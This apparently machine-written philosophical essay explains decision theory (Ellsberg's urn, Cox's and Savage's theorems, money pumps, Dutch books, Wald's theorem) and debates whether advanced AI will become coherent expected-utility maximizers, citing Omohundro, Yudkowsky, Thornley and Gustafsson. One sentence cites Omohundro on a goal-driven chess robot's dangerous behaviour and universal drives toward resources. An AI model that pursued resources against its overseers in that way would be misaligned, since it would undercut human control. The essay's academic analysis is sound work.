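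No probabilities fit both choices. If the bettors care only about their chance of winning $100, the first choice implies that red is more probable than black. The second implies that black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more probable than red.

It doesn't follow that these bettors have no credences. Ellsberg suggests that a person may have a best estimate of the probabilities, here 1/3 for each color, and also a view about how far to trust it. He proposes a rule that scores each bet by

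*r* × (expected utility on the best estimate) + (1 − *r*) × (lowest expected utility on any reasonable estimate),

where *r* measures the person's confidence in the best estimate. He illustrates the rule with an *r* of 1/4, a utility of 6 for winning and a utility of 0 for losing.

| Bet | On the best estimate | Lowest reasonable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
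| Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 |

This agent has a credence of 1/3 in black and 1/3 in red, and prefers to bet on red. Its credences add up to 1 and can satisfy every premise of Cox's theorem.

Besides breaking ties, the rule can make the agent bet on the color it considers less likely, because its credences influence its choices but are not the weights it uses to choose. Suppose the urn held only 8 red balls alongside the 60 others, and the agent's best estimate still divided those 60 evenly. Its credence would be about 0.12 in red and 0.44 in black. With the same low confidence, it would still bet on red, by a score of about 0.71 to 0.66.

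Ellsberg imagines a defender of orthodox theory objecting that such an agent counts the bad possibilities twice, since its best estimate already weights them properly. The cautious bettor replies that the estimate rests on very little, and is good enough for a bet in pennies but not for high stakes. Ellsberg reports that several sophisticated people, including Savage when last tested, kept their choices after thinking through the conflict with the axioms. Cox's theorem can't show that these choices are irrational, although the fact that thoughtful people stand by them doesn't prove that they are rational.

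Defining credences as betting dispositions guarantees the bridge from credences to bets. Frank Ramsey took the degree of a belief to be the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it, and Savage also derived beliefs from choices between bets. But betting dispositions may not satisfy Cox's premises. His premise about "not" implies that if one proposition is more plausible than another, its denial can't also be more plausible than the other's denial. The urn bettor would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet against red than against black. If these dispositions measure plausibility, they violate the premise. So the bridge is either a substantive claim about how an agent uses its credences or a definition, in which case Cox's premises need a new defense.

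### Probabilistic sophistication

Probabilistic sophistication, a precise condition from economics, comes close to the bridge. An agent is probabilistically sophisticated if events can be assigned probabilities such that the agent is always indifferent between an act and the lottery with the matching probabilities. Such an agent cares only about how probable an event is. The urn bettor fails the condition because it prefers a known 1/3 chance to an uncertain prospect that it also estimates at 1/3.

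Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, derived subjective probabilities from choices without assuming expected utility. They wanted to separate an agent's beliefs from its attitude to risk. Earlier derivations had all relied on independence or on a similar axiom of Savage's, so these also yielded expected utility.

Their result lets us see that the bridge alone does not yield expected utility. Suppose an agent uses its own credences to turn every act into a lottery, then scores each lottery by adding half its expected utility to half the utility of its worst possible outcome. With the walker's original utilities and a credence of 0.3 in rain, taking the umbrella scores 3 + 3 = 6 and leaving it at home scores 3.5 + 0 = 3.5. The agent takes the umbrella, although leaving it has the higher expected utility. This agent crosses the bridge but violates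 independence. Someone who starts from Cox's theorem therefore needs both the bridge and the four axioms to reach expected utility.

The bridge is also stronger than probabilistic sophistication in one respect, because it requires the probabilities that fit an agent's choices to be the agent's credences. An agent could have a credence of 0.3 in rain and consistently choose as though the probability were 0.5. If it treated all other events in a similarly orderly way, some set of probabilities would fit its choices, but they would not be its credences.

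### Savage's theorem

Savage's approach begins with preferences alone. A state is a way the world might be, which the agent is unsure about and can't control. An outcome is whatever ultimately matters to the agent. An act assigns an outcome to every state: going for a stroll without an umbrella assigns a miserable wet stroll to rain and a very comfortable one to no rain. An event is a set of states. The agent ranks acts, and no probabilities or utilities appear in the premises. Apart from technicalities, the axioms are:

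- The ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
- If two acts have the same outcomes in some event, changing what they share there doesn't affect which act the agent prefers. This is the sure-thing principle.
- The agent ranks outcomes in the same order whichever event occurs, leaving aside events that it treats as impossible.
- The event on which the agent would rather stake a prize doesn't depend on what the prize is.
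- The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
- If the agent prefers one act to another, it is possible to divide the states into events so small that changing the outcome of either act in any one of them, however drastically, wouldn't reverse the preference.

The sure-thing principle is Savage's counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, and the urn shows what it forbids. A bet on red and a bet on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Changing that shared payment to $100 turns them into bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". The principle therefore requires anyone who preferred red before the change to prefer "red or yellow" after it, but Ellsberg's bettors prefer "black or yellow".

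Savage first infers comparative beliefs from preferences between bets. If the walker would rather have £50 if it rains than £50 if a coin lands heads twice in a row, the walker counts as thinking rain more likely than two heads. The axiom about prizes ensures that this preference would be the same if the prize were £5 or a holiday. Together with the sure-thing principle and the other axioms, it makes "more likely than" behave as probability requires. For example, if rain is more likely than two heads, then rain or an earthquake is more likely than two heads or an earthquake, as long as the earthquake can't coincide with either.

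Coin tosses can turn this ranking of events into numbers. Suppose someone will toss a coin four times. There are 16 possible sequences of heads and tails, and the walker doesn't mind which of them to bet on, so each has a probability of 1/16. If the walker would rather bet on rain than on any four of the sequences together, but would rather bet on any five than on rain, then rain has a probability between 0.25 and about 0.31. More tosses narrow the range toward a single number, 0.3. The axiom about small events guarantees that the agent's world can be divided this finely.

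Once every event has a probability, every act corresponds to a lottery, and utilities follow much as before. Fishburn, in a review of such theories, notes that Savage's derivation contains von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. The derivation yields a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, and together they represent the agent as maximizing expected utility.

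Savage's axioms thus make Cox's theorem unnecessary, because they yield both the laws of probability and the rule of maximizing expected utility without any premise about plausibilities. But they don't help an argument that begins with ideal belief, because they assume far more about preference than Cox's theorem can establish. The forecaster has perfect credences but no preferences, so it doesn't satisfy even Savage's first axiom.

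The first axiom alone requires the agent to have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, since each one counts as an act. One such act leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Another, Thoma's example, brings great happiness even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. Nobody could perform these acts, but the proof requires the agent to rank them. Describing the outcomes in more detail makes the problem worse. How much someone enjoys lemonade depends on the weather, so the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather", and the agent must then rank an act that produces lemonade in hot weather on a cold day.

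The sure-thing principle is plausible only if the agent's choice doesn't affect how probable the states are. Suppose a smoker deciding whether to quit treats each possible lifespan as a state. Quitting makes the longer lifespans more probable, so the smoker can't sensibly compare the two acts one lifespan at a time. Savage would have the smoker use different states, such as the ways a body might react to smoke. But choosing suitable states already requires a judgment about which events are independent of the act, and the theorem was supposed to recover such beliefs from preferences.

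### Ramsey, Jeffrey and Bolker

Ramsey had sketched a theory along these lines in 1926. He assumed that people maximize expected utility and used this assumption to measure their beliefs. Suppose someone is indifferent between a guaranteed outcome with a utility of 6 and a bet that yields a utility of 10 if a proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Ramsey would put this person's degree of belief in the proposition at (6 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.6. He showed that degrees of belief measured this way obey the laws of probability. Savage also derived the expected-utility rule, which Ramsey had assumed.

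The philosopher Richard Jeffrey later proposed a theory that avoids Savage's impossible acts. In Jeffrey's theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and the agent has to rank only propositions it considers possible. The probabilities used to evaluate an act are conditional on the act, so the smoker can describe the problem in terms of lifespans after all. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding representation theorem. The theorem still requires complete, transitive and continuous preferences, along with two further axioms. Jeffrey acknowledged that one of them, impartiality, "is there because we need it".

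Bolker's weaker assumptions produce a weaker result. The same preferences may fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more probable. This is a serious problem for economists who think choices are the only evidence of belief. Others find it unsurprising that people's preferences don't reveal everything they believe.

### Why utilities describe preferences and don't cause them

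A representation theorem derives utilities from preferences, so it does not identify a mechanism that produces those preferences or show that the walker prefers M to L because M has more utility. The umbrella has a utility of 0.6 because the walker is indifferent between the umbrella and a particular lottery, and if that indifference changed, the number would change with it. It would therefore be circular to cite the number to explain the indifference.

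The number is still useful for prediction, though it only summarizes the walker's preferences and doesn't cause them. Given the axioms, one indifference was enough to predict the choice between L and M, which the walker had never faced.

Thoma contrasts two views of utility. On the constructivist view, which Savage held, utilities are only a convenient way to represent preferences. Telling an agent to maximize expected utility then adds nothing to telling it to have preferences that satisfy the axioms and to act on them. On the realist view, utility is a psychological quantity, such as strength of desire, that could explain why someone chooses as they do. Realists can therefore make sense of an agent that has utilities but fails to maximize expected utility. But a representation theorem shows only that the numbers it constructs fit the agent's preferences, so realists need a further argument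 that those numbers match the agent's desires.

The same gap exists for beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* credits the philosopher Lyle Zynda, among others, with pointing out that Savage's probabilities and utilities need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires. Another formula might fit the same preferences and describe the agent's thinking better.

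The reasoner from Cox's theorem whose plausibilities are the square roots of probabilities could evaluate acts by squaring each plausibility before using it as a weight. It would then make the same choices as an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. Savage's theorem represents both with the same probabilities, although the numbers and calculations inside them differ. The encyclopedia replies in its notes that inference to the best explanation seems to favor the expected-utility account. That is a reasonable presumption when nothing else is known about an agent, but it goes beyond what Savage proved.

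### When are Savage's probabilities unique?

Taking square roots preserves the order of an agent's beliefs, but a deeper ambiguity affects which events the agent counts as more probable. Savage's probability function is unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Without this assumption, we can lower the probability of a state and raise the utilities of the outcomes in that state to compensate, leaving every expected utility unchanged.

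In the original description, the walker has the original utilities and a credence of 0.3 in rain. We can also describe the same walker as having a credence of 0.5 in rain if we compensate by multiplying all utilities in rain by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and all utilities in dry weather by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4.

| | Utility in rain | Utility if dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain 0.3: take the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |
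| Credence in rain 0.3: leave it | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Credence in rain 0.5: take the umbrella | 3.6 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Credence in rain 0.5: leave it | 0 | 14 | 7 |

Both descriptions assign the same expected utility to every act defined over these two states, so the two walkers make the same choices. One thinks rain is unlikely and cares equally about rainy and dry days, while the other thinks rain is as likely as not and cares more than twice as much about what happens on dry days as on rainy ones.

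Watching the walker learn doesn't help us choose between the two descriptions. When the dark cloud appears, the credence of 0.3 rises to 0.5, as before, and the credence of 0.5 rises to 0.7. The expected utilities of taking and leaving the umbrella are then 6 and 5 on the first description, and 5.04 and 4.2 on the second. The walker now takes the umbrella on both descriptions, and the ratio of the two expected utilities is the same.

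Savage's axioms do rule out some kinds of dependence on the state. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that an agent with state-dependent utilities satisfies the sure-thing principle but will generally violate the axiom that the size of a prize doesn't affect which event the agent prefers to bet on. If someone enjoys lemonade only in the heat and cocoa only in the cold, the event they prefer to bet on will depend on which drink is the prize. But the rescaling in the table multiplies all the utilities in a state by the same positive number. The axioms can't rule it out, because it changes neither the order of outcomes within a state nor which event the walker prefers to bet on.

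The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane pressed this objection to inferring a unique probability from preferences. Suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 200 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between winning $1 if the rate is 100 and winning $1 if it is 200. If a dollar has the same value to the trader at either rate, the trader must consider the two rates equally probable. But the trader is also indifferent between winning 100 yen at the first rate and 200 yen at the second, since these are the same prizes. If a yen has the same value at either rate, and twice as many yen are worth twice as much, the trader must consider the first rate twice as probable as the second. The trader's preferences are the same in both cases, so they don't reveal which currency keeps its value.

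The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of choices among these bets, since all the descriptions agree on them. But it matters to anyone who wants to infer what an agent believes or how much it cares about an outcome. They have to either assume that utilities are constant across states or find out the agent's credences in some other way, such as by asking it or examining how it works. The second option brings back the bridge premise, because they also have to assume that the agent acts on the credences they find.

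The philosopher James Joyce proposes addressing a similar problem in Jeffrey's theory by adding axioms about belief. Joyce gives the agent two rankings, one of what it prefers and one of what it finds more likely, and imposes axioms on each. With the second ranking, the theorem yields a unique probability function. The two sets of axioms are separate assumptions, and an agent could satisfy either set while violating the other.

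## The view that avoiding self-defeating choices leads to expected utility

Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage proved what follows if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, but they gave no reason to expect a machine to satisfy them. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, granted that it is hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated history will obey any particular list of axioms. He thought a much stronger argument was that breaking them leaves a system worse off.

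The harm comes from what Omohundro calls vulnerabilities, meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources without any benefit from the agent's own point of view. The resources he has in mind are space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), because every computation and physical task needs them. The argument therefore relies only on what the agent already wants, not on anyone else's standard of rationality.

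Vulnerabilities can arise when an agent knows exactly what its options lead to, when it knows only the probabilities (as in roulette), and when it has to estimate the probabilities itself (as at a horse race). Omohundro claims that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximizer. He says expected-utility theory describes people rather badly, but he expects it to describe AI much better.

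### Paying to go in circles

The simplest vulnerability is a circular preference. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky imagines a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer pays a penny to exchange a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, ending up with the original slice and one penny less.

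No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to assign onion a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion. The customer might not mind lacking a utility function, but the lost penny is harder to dismiss because it shows that the customer has pursued a dominated strategy.

The customer has to care about the penny or something else the trades use up. Yudkowsky suggests that the penny can stand for the time spent moving slices, which an effective agent could have used for something else it wanted.

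The money pump also doesn't show which toppings the customer should prefer. There are six ways to rank three toppings without ties, and a customer with any of them would escape the pump. The pump doesn't show that the customer must rank every pair of toppings either, because someone with no view about how onion compares with mushroom has a gap in their preferences, not a circle. Thornley's objection to coherence arguments starts from such gaps.

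### From rankings to prices

Avoiding circular preferences gives an agent a ranking of its options, but expected utility also requires quantities. Yudkowsky's next example is a trader named Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with.

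Alice bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them at 2 and 3, so we can see that something went wrong without knowing how much she likes oranges. If she had used a single exchange rate and refused any worse trade, she could not have lost apples without gaining oranges. Once every fruit has a consistent price in terms of every other, we can express all the prices in one common unit, which Yudkowsky calls utility.

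The same reasoning applies to Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. His options include a liver transplant that saves one life for $1 million, a dialysis machine that saves three lives for $100,000, and hygiene training for nurses that saves an expected 100 lives for $10,000. If he funded the transplant and turned down the other two, he would spend $1 million to save one life when $110,000 could have saved an expected 103. To avoid such waste, he has to apply the same dollar value per life across his whole budget.

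Yudkowsky admits that this holds only roughly when the options are large and can't be divided. With $4 million left, Robert can't fund a $5 million program that saves 15 lives, so he may have to fund one that saves 8 lives for $4 million, at a higher cost per life.

Omohundro's "resource balance principle" is an engineering version of this idea. Suppose a designer has to divide the space in a body between the heart and the lungs. If giving the heart a little more space would help the body more than giving the same space to the lungs, the designer should make the heart bigger and the lungs smaller. In the best design, a little extra space would help the body equally in either organ. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to divide their memory, hardware and code this way.

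### The two-cent switch

None of these cases involves chance. To show why an agent should treat probabilities the way expected utility requires, Yudkowsky adapts Maurice Allais's problem, in which people choose one gamble from each of two pairs.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
| Second pair | 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

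Most people prefer A in the first pair and B in the second. Either choice is reasonable on its own. Choosing A in the first pair can make sense even though B is worth $4.5 million on average, because an extra $4 million may not improve someone's life very much once they have the first million. An expected-utility maximizer should take the certain million if the extra $4 million is worth less than one-ninth as much to them as the first million, and should gamble if it is worth more.

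The two choices don't fit together, however. Let U(1) be the utility of $1 million and U(5) the utility of $5 million, with the utility of nothing set at zero. Preferring A in the first pair requires

U(1) > 0.9 × U(5).

Preferring B in the second pair requires 0.45 × U(5) > 0.5 × U(1), and doubling both sides gives

0.9 × U(5) > U(1).

No utilities satisfy both. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning halved, so anyone who switches from A to B violates independence.

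Yudkowsky then shows how this violation can lose the agent money. He imagines a switch with two settings, A and B, that starts at A. Someone is about to toss a coin. If it lands heads, the agent gets nothing, and if it lands tails, the agent gets whichever option from the first pair the switch is set to. Before the toss, the agent therefore faces the second pair: a 50% chance of $1 million with the switch at A, or a 45% chance of $5 million with the switch at B. It prefers B, so it pays a penny to move the switch.

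The coin lands tails. The agent now faces the first pair, in which it prefers the certain million, so it pays another penny to move the switch back to A. It has spent two cents, and the switch is where it started. If the coin had landed heads, the agent would have won nothing and still been a penny down. Leaving the switch alone would have been better in both cases, so that strategy dominates the one the agent followed.

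This is a much better argument for independence than pointing out that the axiom sounds reasonable. But it assumes that the agent pays the first penny without considering what it will want after the toss. An agent that foresaw the second payment could refuse to make the first, and critics have based objections on this possibility.

Yudkowsky also considers whether certainty might be valuable in itself. Knowing what will happen helps people plan, but this benefit should grow steadily with confidence rather than leap at 100%, and the agent has only a minute before the toss. Someone might also enjoy feeling certain. Yudkowsky concedes that this feeling does not fit into the theory, where probabilities only weight utilities, but he doubts that a minute of comfort is worth giving up a good chance of another $4 million.

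That last reply is weaker than the switch argument. Yudkowsky starts his essay from the proverb that there is no disputing taste, and an agent that values a minute of certainty that highly has lost nothing by its own standards. He can fairly say that few people would endorse such a taste on reflection, but that is a judgment about which values are sensible, and the argument was meant to avoid relying on such judgments.

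### What a Dutch book can establish

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee them a loss. Suppose a bookmaker will buy or sell any number of tickets at these prices, which are Yudkowsky's: $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, $0.70 for one that pays $1 if the path floods and is refunded if it doesn't rain, and $0.20 for one that pays $1 if it rains and the path floods. The third ticket should be priced at 0.60 × 0.70 = $0.42, so a customer sells the bookmaker ten of each of the first two and buys ten of the third. The customer makes $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the path floods. Only prices that obey the laws of probability protect the bookmaker from every Dutch book.

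Dutch book arguments constrain credences and betting prices, but not preferences among outcomes. As Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems*, an agent whose credences pass every Dutch book test may still violate any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The bookmaker could correct the third price and still have circular preferences about pizza.

Dutch book arguments also rely on much of what a newcomer to expected utility would question. Yudkowsky lists some of these doubts, such as why anyone should buy and sell bets at the same price, or treat winning a dollar as exactly the opposite of losing one. He presents Dutch books as an addition to a larger case, in which other theorems have to show why an agent should weight events by numbers at all.

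### Wald's complete class theorem

For that purpose, Yudkowsky says that "the real argument you're looking for" is, as far as he understands it, Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. He says he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration, but a small example conveys much of the idea.

Suppose the world is in one of two states, and an agent has to choose a policy without knowing which. One policy yields 4 in the first state and 0 in the second, written (4, 0). Another yields (0, 4), and a third yields (1, 1). Tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two policies yields an average of 2 in each state, so this mixture dominates (1, 1).

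No assignment of probabilities to the two states would justify choosing (1, 1) either. If the first state has probability *p*, the first policy has an expected utility of 4*p* and the second has 4(1 − *p*). At least one of these is always 2 or more, while the expected utility of (1, 1) is always 1.

If the compromise's payoffs rise to (3, 3), nothing dominates it, because a mixture of the other two policies can give more than 3 in one state only by giving less than 1 in the other. The compromise also maximizes expected utility for any *p* from 1/4 to 3/4. The theorem generalizes this connection. If there are finitely many states and policies, and the agent may randomize, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the states.

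The result is easier to understand on a graph that plots each policy as a point, with its payoff in the first state on one axis and its payoff in the second on the other. Mixtures of policies fill in the area between the points. An undominated policy lies on the upper right edge of that area, where a straight line can touch the edge without cutting into the area. The line's slope is a rate of exchange between payoffs in the two states. That rate can be written as a price for payoffs in each state, like Alice's prices for fruit, and the probabilities are these prices scaled to add up to 1.

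The theorem also covers policies that respond to evidence. Suppose the walker has the original utilities and, as before, a dark cloud appears on 70% of rainy days and 30% of dry ones. The walker can choose among four policies.

| Policy | Average payoff if it rains | Average payoff if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 6 | 6 |
| Never take it | 0 | 10 |
| Take it only if there is a cloud | 4.2 | 8.8 |
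| Take it only if there is no cloud | 1.8 | 7.2 |

Taking the umbrella only when there is a cloud is better in both states than taking it only when there isn't, so nobody with these utilities should follow the second policy. The minimizer follows it, so avoiding domination rules out the minimizer, as long as the utilities in the table are its own. Taking the umbrella only when there is a cloud maximizes expected utility for any initial credence in rain between about 0.22 and 0.61. Within that range, a walker who updated on the cloud by Bayes's rule and then maximized expected utility would do the same.

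The worst-case chooser always takes the umbrella. No other policy dominates this one. It is optimal for anyone whose initial credence in rain is above about 0.61, but the worst-case chooser's is 0.3. Wald's theorem guarantees that some probabilities would make an undominated policy optimal, but they may not be the agent's own credences. An agent can therefore avoid every dominated policy without maximizing expected utility given its own credences.

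The theorem also assumes a lot about value. Wald worked with numerical losses, so each policy already has a score in each state, like the payoffs here. Where chance operates within a state, as with the cloud, the theorem assumes from the start that those scores are averaged. Thornley adds that the theorem applies only if the agent's preferences within each state are complete and transitive. Given these assumptions, the theorem shows how an undominated policy must trade off one state against another.

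That is a substantial result, but it doesn't help someone who starts from ideal belief, because Wald's premises include no credences. He starts with a scale of loss in each state and derives the probability-like weights from it.

### Why a capable machine would stop losing

Even if every departure from expected utility exposed an agent to some loss, we would need a further argument to show that advanced AI will not have such weaknesses. Yudkowsky gives one in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. His example is an agent that pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 more to go on to San Jose, and another $50 to return to Berkeley.

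Several things could stop these trips. The agent might notice that it has spent $150 to end up where it started, and change its habits. Its programmers might notice first, since they don't want to pay for the taxis. A training process that rewards good results would tend to favor versions of the agent that stayed put. None of this requires anyone to know decision theory, because even someone who has never heard of transitivity can see that a circular taxi ride wastes money.

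Omohundro illustrates his contrast between natural selection and self-improvement with a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If the species had evolved among such bumpers, the males that ignored them would have had more offspring and the habit would have died out. A self-improving machine could look for such a weakness before encountering a situation that triggered it.

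In *Rational agents have universal drives*, a later version of the argument, Omohundro (2013) calls rational systems "a kind of attracting surface" for systems undergoing self-improvement. He says that a sufficiently powerful system should aim to approximate the best behavior possible with its resources, and that it will become more rational as it acquires more of them. This claim is about how systems change as they gain resources, so a particular machine's remaining mistakes don't refute it.

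### The limits Yudkowsky sets

Yudkowsky's own conclusion is more modest than "advanced AI will maximize expected utility". He admits that his demonstrations are not proofs and that he doesn't know even 5% of the variants in the literature.

The Arbital entry gives an example of why perfect coherence would take too much computation. Suppose someone asks an agent how likely a mathematical claim is to be true, and the agent says 40%. The person then asks how likely it is that the claim and a lemma, a smaller result that helps to prove it, are both true. The agent sees from the lemma how a proof might go and says 55%. These answers are incoherent, because two statements can't be more probable together than one of them is alone. The agent has received no new evidence about the world and has only thought of something it didn't have time to think of before. Even a very advanced agent would sometimes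 be incoherent in this way.

For this reason, Yudkowsky's conclusion is about how the agent looks to people. Any serious incoherence that a person could predict would also be easy enough for the agent to find and remove. The agent will still make serious mistakes, but we should expect to be unable to predict which ones. Similarly, a chess grandmaster's moves aren't perfect, but a beginner watching the game can't do better than to assume that each move is good.

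This is a sensible guide for a weak observer, but it covers only mistakes that leave the agent worse off. According to the entry itself, an advanced agent might keep some predictable incoherence that does no damage, because removing it would not be worth even a little computing power.

The entry lists other ways the argument could fail. Something better than probability theory and decision theory may exist, since people haven't been looking for very long. Developers might also build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of hardware, and prevent it from modifying itself or creating other agents. Such a system could remain visibly incoherent. The entry advises developers not to make safety depend on an advanced agent becoming coherent unless they have further safeguards.

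### Assuming goals and deriving expected utility

Some defenders of the coherence argument think its critics have mistaken its starting point. These defenders read Yudkowsky as assuming that an agent pursues goals and concluding that expected utility is the right mathematical model of such an agent, not as trying to prove that every intelligent system has goals.

The examples support this reading. Robert wants to save lives, Alice wants fruit, and the pizza customer wants to keep the penny. Without some such desire, the agent would have nothing to lose, and the argument could not begin. Yudkowsky's general claim is also conditional. He argues that if we can sensibly view an agent as doing as well as possible at anything, we must be able to view it as assigning consistent relative values to the things it wants.

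Omohundro is more explicit. His definition of an intelligent system already includes a goal, and his 2008 paper attributes the chess robot's dangerous behavior to "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems". Shah, who criticizes the wider use of coherence arguments, reads him the same way in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

This narrower argument, that goal-directed agents maximize expected utility, is easier to defend. But the fourth claim in the argument from ideal reasoning to dangerous AI is the converse, that agents that maximize expected utility are goal-directed. The converse doesn't follow, just as all good chess players obey the rules of chess but many people who obey the rules play badly.

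Even some of those who accept the narrower reading think that knowing an agent maximizes a utility function is not much help in predicting what it will do, unless something limits which utility functions it might have. They take this as a reason to look for better theorems about goal-directed agents. The model is more useful when the goal is already known. An engineer who knows that a robot is trying to win chess games can expect it to avoid wasting computing time and to move that time to wherever it wins the most games. But the engineer had to learn the goal in some other way, for example from the robot's design or training.

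## The view that agents can avoid sure losses without maximizing expected utility

The coherence argument rests on the claim that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it maximizes expected utility. Writers on AI usually credit this claim to "coherence theorems". In his 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cited and concluded that none of them establishes the claim. He also argues that the claim is false, because an agent whose preferences have gaps can avoid dominated strategies by following a simple policy.

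### What the cited theorems cover

Cox's theorem and the Dutch book arguments concern only belief, and Wald's complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. That leaves the representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker, which do not involve dominated strategies.

In his 2007 paper, Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities alone. Thornley objects that the derivation overlooks both completeness and continuity. Omohundro assumes that non-circular preferences rank every pair of options, but they may leave some pairs unranked, as in the pizza toppings example.

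Money pumps do bear on domination, but they are arguments rather than theorems because they depend on assumptions about how an agent behaves over a series of choices. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson developed them most carefully in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so anyone who doubts completeness also has reason to doubt his case for those three axioms. Gustafsson also asks what rationality requires of an agent, whereas the coherence argument depends on a prediction about what advanced AI will do.

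### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent can also lack a preference without being indifferent, and that we can tell this apart from indifference by making one option slightly better. On this view, completeness doesn't follow from the fact that an agent offered two options has to do something, though it can seem to.

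Someone who doesn't mind which of two pots of ten one-dollar bills they get will take the first if another bill is added to it, which shows that they were indifferent. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be unable to decide, even if a dollar is added to the egg. This person has a preferential gap between the egg and the album. A much larger addition, such as a million dollars, might settle the choice, though the definition doesn't require that any addition would.

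No utility function can represent this gap. If the person has no preference between the egg and the album, the two must have the same utility. If they also have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar, those two must as well. The egg would then have the same utility with or without the dollar, but the person prefers to have the dollar.

One critic in the comments challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system that has such gaps and isn't obviously foolish. Another commenter suggested that an AI might leave options unranked because comparing everything takes too much computation, or because it learned its values from people, who also have gaps. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows that the gaps would survive further training.

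### A pump for completeness

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a way to exploit gaps, which Gustafsson later discussed. Suppose the agent has the egg and knows that it can swap the egg for the album and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar.

The agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so it has no preference against the first swap. It also doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so it has no preference against the second. If it accepts both, it ends up with the egg and a dollar less than it started with.

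The agent's preferences don't require it to accept both swaps. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse, by the agent's own preferences, than one it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up the egg for the album, this policy stops it from trading the album for the egg minus a dollar. Keeping the album doesn't violate its preferences, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

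In other cases, the policy won't require an agent that knows what choices are coming to act against a preference. Suppose the agent turns down A and later has to choose between B and C. The policy would conflict with a preference only if it ruled out B for being worse than A and the agent preferred B to C. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A. But an agent that knew this was coming would have taken A in the first place, since everything it could get by moving on was worse.

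This proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades it will be offered, and that it can predict its later choices and take them into account now. An agent without such foresight can end up worse off. For example, it might turn down $10 because it expects a choice between $9 and $11, then be offered $9 or $8 instead. But complete preferences would not have helped, because the agent was wrong about what it would be offered.

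The original policy also ruled out some sensible trades. Suppose an agent turns down an apple for a ticket in a generous lottery, the ticket loses, and someone then offers a slightly bruised apple for the losing ticket. The policy would forbid the trade because the bruised apple is worse than the apple the agent turned down. After a commenter raised a case like this, Thornley restricted the policy to situations in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the earlier option.

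### Gustafsson's stronger pump

Gustafsson also argues that an agent with gaps can be forced to lose. His argument assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, not on options it turned down earlier. He calls this premise Decision-Tree Separability.

In the case of the egg and the album, the argument starts with the second swap. By separability, accepting the egg minus a dollar can't be irrational, because the agent doesn't prefer the album, which is the only alternative still available. Yet accepting both swaps is irrational, since it leaves the agent worse off than it needed to be. Gustafsson assumes that an irrational sequence of choices must include at least one irrational choice, so the mistake has to be the first swap. He concludes that an agent should never pass up an available option for a later choice between a worse version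 of it and something the agent can't rank against either version. Using this as a general requirement, he constructs a series of choices in which an agent with gaps has to pursue a dominated strategy.

Thornley points out that the coherence argument would need a different version of separability, the claim that an advanced AI's choices will in fact not depend on options it can no longer reach. This claim is false of any AI that follows his policy, and an AI with gaps has a good reason to follow that policy.

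Even as a claim about rationality, Gustafsson's requirement is hard to accept in some cases. A commenter imagines someone who can't rank apples against bananas. This person can have a banana now or wait and choose between an apple and a slightly worse banana. The requirement is to take the banana now, but the person could just as well wait and take the apple. The risk of choosing the worse banana is a reason not to wait only if they can't trust themselves to carry out a very easy plan.

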